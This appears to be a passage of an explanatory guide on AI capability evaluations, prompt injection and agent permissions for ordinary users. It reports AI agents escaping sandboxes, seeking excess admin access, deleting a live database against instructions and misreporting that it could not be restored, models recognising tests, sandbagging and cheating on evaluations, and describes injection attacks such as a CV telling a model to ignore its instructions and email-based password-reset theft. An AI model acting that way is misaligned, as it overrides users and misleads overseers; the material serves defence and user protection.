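Ten attempts are also too few to measure the rate precisely. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. The rise from three to six between April and May could therefore be luck, since two equally good models that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least that much in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. However, the later version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a range that includes the kind of systems that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that range, so that failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial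 systems.

Zero Energy is much harder. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches individual computers for attacks. The models' only objective was to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research network. They had no login details or instructions on how to proceed.

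GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra was slower and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Even so, 12 successes out of 12 would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the same calculation used for a run of harmless chatbot answers.

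In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular describes another comparison of OpenAI's models, which it carried out with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the main set (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). On the Zero Energy range, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored zero. The size of the gap between the two models can depend on how hard the test is, so a jump from zero to 100% on one range doesn't show how much more dangerous the newer model is in general.

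The simulation was easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's settings also let the models reach protected systems sooner than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

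But Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also observed that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Such break-ins can affect people who never use a chatbot, because a shop or clinic that holds their details may have a weaker network.

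### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

Dangerous capabilities in biology are harder to test with software alone, because a model can describe a laboratory procedure correctly to someone who then contaminates the sample. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI has overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse. It also calls for more studies of how much more would-be attackers can do with a model's help. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed that a model that does well on its own may add little when a person has to use it.

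In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices do laboratory biology. Among the 153 participants, they found no significant difference between groups in the main outcome. A secondary estimate of the effect was too uncertain to show whether AI had helped.

A trial of that size could easily miss a worthwhile effect if the task is hard, so finding no significant difference wouldn't show that AI didn't help. As a hypothetical example, suppose the researchers split 153 people evenly and 10% of those without AI succeed. AI would have to raise the success rate to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI doubled the rate to 20%, the trial would detect the difference only about 40% of the time.

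The result is evidence against the idea that giving novices a mid-2025 chatbot turns most of them into competent laboratory workers, because an effect that large would have been hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, since a year of progress reversed METR's estimate for programmers.

Anthropic used a different exercise to assess Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results from the system card. In a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in a scenario about rare earths. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the less capable Opus 5.5.

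Those numbers suggest much more help than the novices received, but they are estimates of what would have happened without AI. METR's programmers made a similar estimate and got even the direction wrong. No report in the exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to treat small variations on existing work as new.

The blogger agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have met the threshold. This is a serious problem for thresholds in general, because a developer may still have to make a judgement after dozens of careful tests, and outsiders can't check that judgement unless someone wrote down the criteria beforehand. Anthropic says it holds its view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

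### Why a user can't see these capabilities

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and organisations have to apply for direct access to it.

When Fable blocks a request, another model answers it. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the blocked requests were harmless. For Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Someone testing Fable's hacking ability may therefore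 be measuring the older Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic also keeps adjusting what Fable answers and what it blocks. In August 2026, it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless questions, but it continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A biology student who was refused in July and got answers in mid-August might have thought the model had learned more biology, when Anthropic had changed the safeguard. In November, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests, again with no loss of protection, according to the company.

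A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, because a refusal shows only that a safeguard worked on that request. AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards before testing them. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it says that its results do not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on, as they are in public use. If the public version refuses a customer's request to break into a company's network, the underlying model still has the ability that AISI measured.

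One refusal is also weak evidence that the safeguard will stop someone more persistent. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safeguards, and said it worked on the best-defended systems. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no jailbreak of the most serious kind for Fable 5.1. Both reports can be true, because a search can miss jailbreaks that exist.

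Safeguards offer less protection on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe these models' safeguards as relatively easy to remove, so a refusal from one is almost no evidence of what another person could do with a modified copy. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027, because AISI has found that they trail the leading models by four to six months.

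Even without safeguards, a user would be unlikely to discover what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. They would need a network to attack, suitable tools, a way to tell whether the attack had worked, and hours to let the model run. At roughly three words for every four tokens, the model's median attempt involved as much text as 500 novels, far more than comes from asking a chatbot whether it knows how to hack.

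### Two tests for two decisions

Informal probing and formal capability evaluation differ at almost every point.

| | Informal probing | Formal capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this product handle my tasks well, and can I see any faults? | What can this model do when someone makes it try? |
| Object tested | The product as it is today, on one person's account | A particular version of a model, often before release |
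| Safeguards | On | Often off or reduced |
| Effort | A few prompts over minutes or hours | Tools, specialist staff and up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Sample | Whatever the user thinks of or needs | A planned set of tasks, usually with repeated attempts |
| Scoring | The user's own judgement | Set criteria, often with human performance for comparison |
| Decision served | Whether to use the product, and for what | Whether to release the model, and with which safeguards |

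A model that crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, such as one that can take over a research network, can still be a sound writing aid. OpenAI gives both Astra models its highest risk rating for cybersecurity, "critical", and Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that AISI's results support that rating. Yet OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises the newer one for slides, spreadsheets and documents. The rating doesn't measure how likely the model is to invent a clause in a tenancy agreement, which is what somebody who wants help with a letter to their landlord needs to know.

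The opposite mismatch is more likely to hurt an ordinary user. A model can be too weak to worry a cybersecurity tester and still persuade someone to ignore a dangerous headache. AISI tested GPT-4o on The Last Ones, and it never finished the attack, although it had a smaller token budget than the newest models. Yet GPT-4o was one of the chatbots that failed to help people in the medical trial, and it became sycophantic in April 2025.

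Thresholds for weapons or hacking would not have caught those faults, because they come from ordinary conversations with people who mean no harm. The Singapore Consensus treats mental health and consumer protection as a separate area with different research needs, including real-world trials and a gradual release to users, as in medicine. System cards cover some of this. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes tests of how the model handles requests that touch on users' wellbeing, and reports mixed results across its standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5. For a reader worried about a teenager, the wellbeing tests are more relevant than the material on bioweapons.

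The separation is less clear for agents. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in which Mythos worked inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep software away from the rest of the computer. The model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If an agent tends to go beyond what it was asked to do, its technical skill could matter to an ordinary user who has connected it to their accounts. The fall in these rates also shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily more inclined to do this.

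### What a capability evaluation can't rule out

Passing a capability evaluation proves that a model can do the task under test conditions, but failing doesn't prove that it can't, because someone with better tools, a larger budget or a cleverer approach might have succeeded with the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in July, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The model then failed every attempt at Zero Energy, though AISI says that it might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

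The highest performance that testers have seen is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling". A home user with 20 harmless answers could reduce the uncertainty by asking more questions of the same kind, but repeating AISI's test would not show what the model could do with a better set-up.

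The result sets a lower limit on Astra's ability, but not on the harm it could cause. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI on the obstacles outside the laboratory, where an attacker would have to get past the model's safeguards and monitoring, gain entry to the network, and avoid or outrun any security team. The result may therefore understate what Astra can do in a simulation while overstating what a criminal could soon do with it. Nobody has measured how far these two errors cancel out.

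The developers who added safeguards for biology in 2025 did so as a precaution, because they didn't know whether their models were dangerous. A news report that a company "could not rule out" a capability is easy to misread as a finding that its model has that capability.

Bengio and colleagues say that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models exploit loopholes in tests and more often recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any of its other recent models, and acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Exploiting loopholes can instead raise a model's score. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check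 how a model reached its answer before crediting it.

The tests themselves can also do damage. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached real systems outside the test, and AISI disclosed a case in which agents had acted against real people and organisations.

Developers run many of these evaluations on their own models. They have the best access, but they also want to sell the product, and they choose both the tests and the thresholds. Outside testing reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. AISI, METR and a third organisation, Frontier Design, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model's risk in automating AI research was low.

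Outsiders can also interpret the same evidence differently. The blogger thezvi disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. thezvi bases the objection on an estimate in a METR report that AI was already speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as three. That estimate was for a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

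Evaluations also go out of date quickly. Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones improved within weeks because AISI received a later version of the same model, with no new public release. AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution to Zero Energy took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI warns that, at this rate, models may be able to solve new ranges before it finishes building them.

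## What a user can inspect without testing: permissions, data and stakes

An email assistant without permission to send mail can't send a bad message, whichever model it runs on. That stays true after an update, late in a long conversation, and whether or not the model can recognise a test. A user can therefore learn more about the worst an agent could do from ten minutes in the settings menu than from an afternoon of asking it trial questions.

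But permissions limit only what a product can do to accounts, files and money. A chatbot with no permissions can still tell a parent the wrong dose of medicine for a child, or become the only one a lonely person confides in. For uses like these, the user has to examine the task instead of the settings.

### How a stranger's email can give an agent orders

Agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, message or file, and the AI product follows them as if the user had written them. A security executive interviewed in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* describes white letters on a white background, placed between an email's "kind regards" and the signature.

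David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this is hard to fix. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Programmers can make a database treat such text as data, but a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next.

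David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted this possibility in December 2025.

Injected text can only use the abilities the agent already has. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (anything an attacker could have written), and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, look up something private and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing.

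### One mail assistant, with each permission removed

Suppose someone lets an assistant read their whole mailbox, search the web, and send and delete mail. The mailbox contains private data, but it also contains untrusted content, because anyone who knows the address can send text to it. The assistant can send data out by email or by opening a web address that includes the data. Connecting this one account therefore gives an attacker everything needed to steal the data.

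Willison imagines an attacker sending the user an email with instructions for the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them. The attacker would ask a shop to reset the user's password, and the shop would email the user a link. The assistant would forward the link to the attacker and delete the original. The attacker could then choose a new password and take over the account, and the user might never see the shop's message.

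| Permission removed | What the user would set up | Harm that becomes impossible | Use that is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | A separate address with no old mail and no accounts linked to it | Theft of the main mailbox or its reset links | Searching old mail, and replies that draw on it |
| Untrusted content | Access only to notes and drafts that the user wrote | Orders from a stranger's email | Sorting and summarising new mail |
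| A way to send data out | Reading and drafting only, with no sending, web access or loading of outside images | Forwarding the reset link to the attacker | Automatic replies and online searches |

Most people would lose the least with the last row, because the assistant can still summarise the morning's mail and draft replies, and the user presses "send". Letting the assistant read mail only from known contacts is a weaker version of the second row, since an attacker may have broken into a contact's account.

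The user has to block every route by which data can leave, and some are hard to spot because they look harmless. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without asking. Those emails could contain images stored on an outside website. When the user opened an email, the request for the image could send an attacker download links to the user's files.

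Preventing an assistant from sending data out doesn't stop it from deleting mail, which is a separate permission. To cover both, David C recommends that while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more power than that person. A stranger can't delete your mail, so an assistant shouldn't be able to delete it while reading a stranger's email.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker, although injected text can still make an answer wrong. In June 2026 OpenAI was rolling it out to personal accounts, including free ones. OpenAI's head of security said it was meant for people at higher risk and made ChatGPT less useful in some ways. Willison likes the design but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker.

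### How often the attacks succeed

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both report injection tests by Gray Swan, a security company. The table also includes Anthropic's own test of agents that browse the web.

| Test | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5, without added safeguards | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
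| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5, without added safeguards | 3.7% of attempts |
| Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 in auto mode | 0% of attempts |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the larger set of attacks, so Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. Models have improved quickly, however. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts in the same browsing test succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5.

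In auto mode, one safeguard scans incoming text for hidden instructions and another blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is a good result, but by the calculation used earlier for harmless answers, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

A low success rate matters more here than a low rate of ordinary mistakes, because attackers look for the cases that fail and reuse what works. One hidden message on a public web page can reach every agent that opens the page. In Gray Swan's test, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, if 100,000 agents opened the page, 200 would follow the hidden message. The real number could be lower, because Gray Swan used attacks that had worked on several models, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly how their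 target is set up. It could also be higher if an attacker found a new attack.

Many tests give little reassurance if they all use the same trick. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a university study in which researchers trained a small model to resist attacks found by two automated tools. One tool had collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack afterwards. It was hijacked in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The researchers think many of the 7,132 attacks were rewordings of a few tricks.

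Their own defence cut the success rate of standard attacks to less than 0.5%. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

Some providers publish fewer injection results than others. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found none for Google's Gemini models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, but PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in the problem.

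OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of generative AI. It advises developers to give a model only the access it needs and to have a person approve high-risk actions. David C recommends using ordinary software to enforce fixed limits on what the system can do, and is wary of any product that claims to "stop" injection. If a user couldn't accept the remaining risk, David C suggests, the task may not suit a language model.

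### Two cases, and the settings that would have helped

In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, got Claude's ordinary chat product to reveal a user's name, home city and employer, which were in its memory of past conversations. Anthropic had prevented Claude from opening web addresses it had made up, since an address can carry stolen data, but Claude could still follow links on a page it had already opened.

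Paul built a website that asked AI assistants to identify their user by following alphabetical links, one letter at a time. The site's owner could then read the user's details from the order in which Claude opened the pages. This was a demonstration, and Anthropic has fixed the flaw. Turning off memory would have exposed much less information, and turning off web access would have blocked the attack.

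An AI agent can do damage even when no attacker is involved. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business community for software founders, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,000 executives, although he had instructed it not to change anything. The agent also produced a message that the data couldn't be restored, which turned out to be wrong.

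Lemkin relied on an instruction when he needed to restrict the agent's access. If the agent had been able to reach only a copy of the database, it could not have deleted the original, whether or not it followed his instruction. Replit's chief executive promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically. Someone who wants an agent to tidy a folder of family photographs can protect the originals in the same way, by giving it access only to a copy.

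Agents may also try to get more access than a task needs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it. If a program that only needs to read a calendar requests "full access to your account", a user can refuse without knowing anything about the model.

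People also forget about access they have given. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that 76% of the company agents examined by Arrakis Security had not run for 60 days but still had their connections. Some were probably on monthly or quarterly schedules, and Arrakis has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells security. A private user can easily have the same problem after trying an assistant for a weekend. Most large email and cloud services list connected apps on a page where the user can remove any they no longer need.

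Add-ons deserve the same attention because they can bring their own instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security, another security vendor, examined suspicious "skills", which are add-ons that teach an agent a task, and found that 44% contained instructions to send data out. The figure covers only skills that Ox had already flagged, so it doesn't apply to skills in general, but it is a good reason to check who publishes a skill before installing it.

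### Whether people read approval prompts

Approval requests catch mistakes only if people read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the tendency to stop paying close attention "approval fatigue."

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. They may still be reading the requests, since most are probably safe. So Anthropic hired a research vendor to run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

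The testers had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. People might be more careful with their own bank account. But the stakes were equally low throughout the session, so low stakes don't explain why testers caught fewer commands later on.

Auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Willison agrees that automated checks are better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

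Anthropic used these figures to justify its own product. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an earlier independent study, tested auto mode with 128 requests that left unclear how far the user's permission extended. Auto mode missed a significantly higher share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported at the time, partly because it did not check edits to files. Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode.

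Permission modes matter outside programming too. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, Claude takes safe actions without asking, and a check blocks risky ones. Anyone who assumes Claude will always ask first should look at which mode it is in.

Approval may work better when an agent asks rarely and about something important. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may reject many plans because they want something different, not because they spotted a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans.

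OpenAI tells its agents when to stop and ask, for example before a purchase. In deliberately difficult office tasks, this policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the model behind OpenAI's dots, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy made no real difference to how often Astra exposed data (4.3% of cases without it, 4.5% with it). These tests measure how well a model follows the policy, but a real user might still approve the wrong purchase.

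TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends keeping human approval for payments, password use, data exports, access changes, and destructive actions. A user who can choose which actions need approval could start with that list and let the agent do harmless tasks, such as labelling mail, without asking. They would then see fewer requests and have more reason to read each one.

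### What providers keep and use for training

Data settings control what happens to conversations after they end. The table gives the main terms for personal accounts as of late 2025. Providers revise these terms, and their privacy pages give the current versions.

| Product | Use for training | How long the provider keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days |
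| Claude | The user chooses | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days after deletion |
| Gemini | On while the activity setting is on | 18 months by default, or up to 72 hours with the setting off |

Deletion and training settings have exceptions. Google kept chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even if the user deleted them. OpenAI could train on a whole conversation if the user rated any answer in it, even with training turned off. Providers also keep some material longer for safety or legal reasons. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for several months. Business accounts usually have stricter terms, and providers generally don't train on their data by default.

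Turning off training can reduce how much a company studies a conversation later. For instance, when Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions for harmful actions, it used only accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. But turning off training does not stop the provider from storing the conversation, and it does not protect against prompt injection.

Memory is usually a separate setting, and for many people it matters more. It determines what the product can bring up in later chats and what an attacker could extract, as in Paul's demonstration. ChatGPT offers temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history or add to its memory. They are useful for a single question about a medical result, although OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days.

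None of these settings lets users take back what they have already shared. A nurse who pastes in a patient's notes has disclosed them to the AI provider, whether or not the provider trains on them. It is safer to remove the name and other identifying details first, or not to paste the notes at all.

### Four questions about the task

A user can answer the remaining questions without opening the product:

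1. How bad would an error be if I didn't notice it?
2. Can I check the answer independently?
3. Can I undo the action?
4. How long, and how personally, will I use it?

Anthropic scored the harm in its real coding sessions on a scale that combines the first and third questions. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 because the user could fully reverse it. Deleting records from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A leak scores so high because it can't be undone once people have read the code. The same applies to private information at home, where someone whose medical history leaks can't change it as they would a stolen password.

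The chatbot's confidence doesn't help with the second question. Anthropic used automated tools to review more than a million of Opus 5's training transcripts and found a surprising number of cases in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. In one, Opus 5 had to solve a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. It guessed "B" in its private reasoning because that was the typical answer, then told the user it had worked out how the lines met at the edges. Most of these cases involved mathematics, and they came from training rather than public use. Still, a fluent explanation can be as unreliable as the answer it supports, so a check has to come from outside the chatbot.

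The fourth question is about harm that can't be seen in any single answer. OpenAI tests its models in long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance because some problems may emerge only over many messages. It reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. But these simulations can't measure whether a real person sees less of their friends after six months.

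The answers are mostly reassuring for the dinner recipe in the opening example, and the product needs no access to anything. If the recipe involves a danger nobody can taste, such as botulism or an allergen, the cook should check that detail against a reliable source.

A wrong answer to the parent's question about medicine is dangerous, but the answer is easy to check. If the parent gets the dose from the package or a pharmacist, the chatbot can still help by explaining an unfamiliar word on the label. If the parent can't check the dose, the chatbot's answer isn't good enough to act on, however well the model scored on a medical exam.

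The user can change what the mailbox assistant is allowed to do in the settings. If it can only read and draft, it can't send anything the user would need to take back. It could still leave an important deadline out of a summary, so someone expecting an email from a court or a hospital should look for it themselves. The user can wait to allow sending until they have seen a few weeks of drafts, and even then they could allow it only for routine replies.

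The settings help least for someone who talks to a chatbot every night. Turning off memory limits what could leak and may reduce flattery, but a chatbot that forgets yesterday's conversation may also be less comforting. This person could instead write down now how often they see friends and how well they sleep, then compare that with the same notes in two months.
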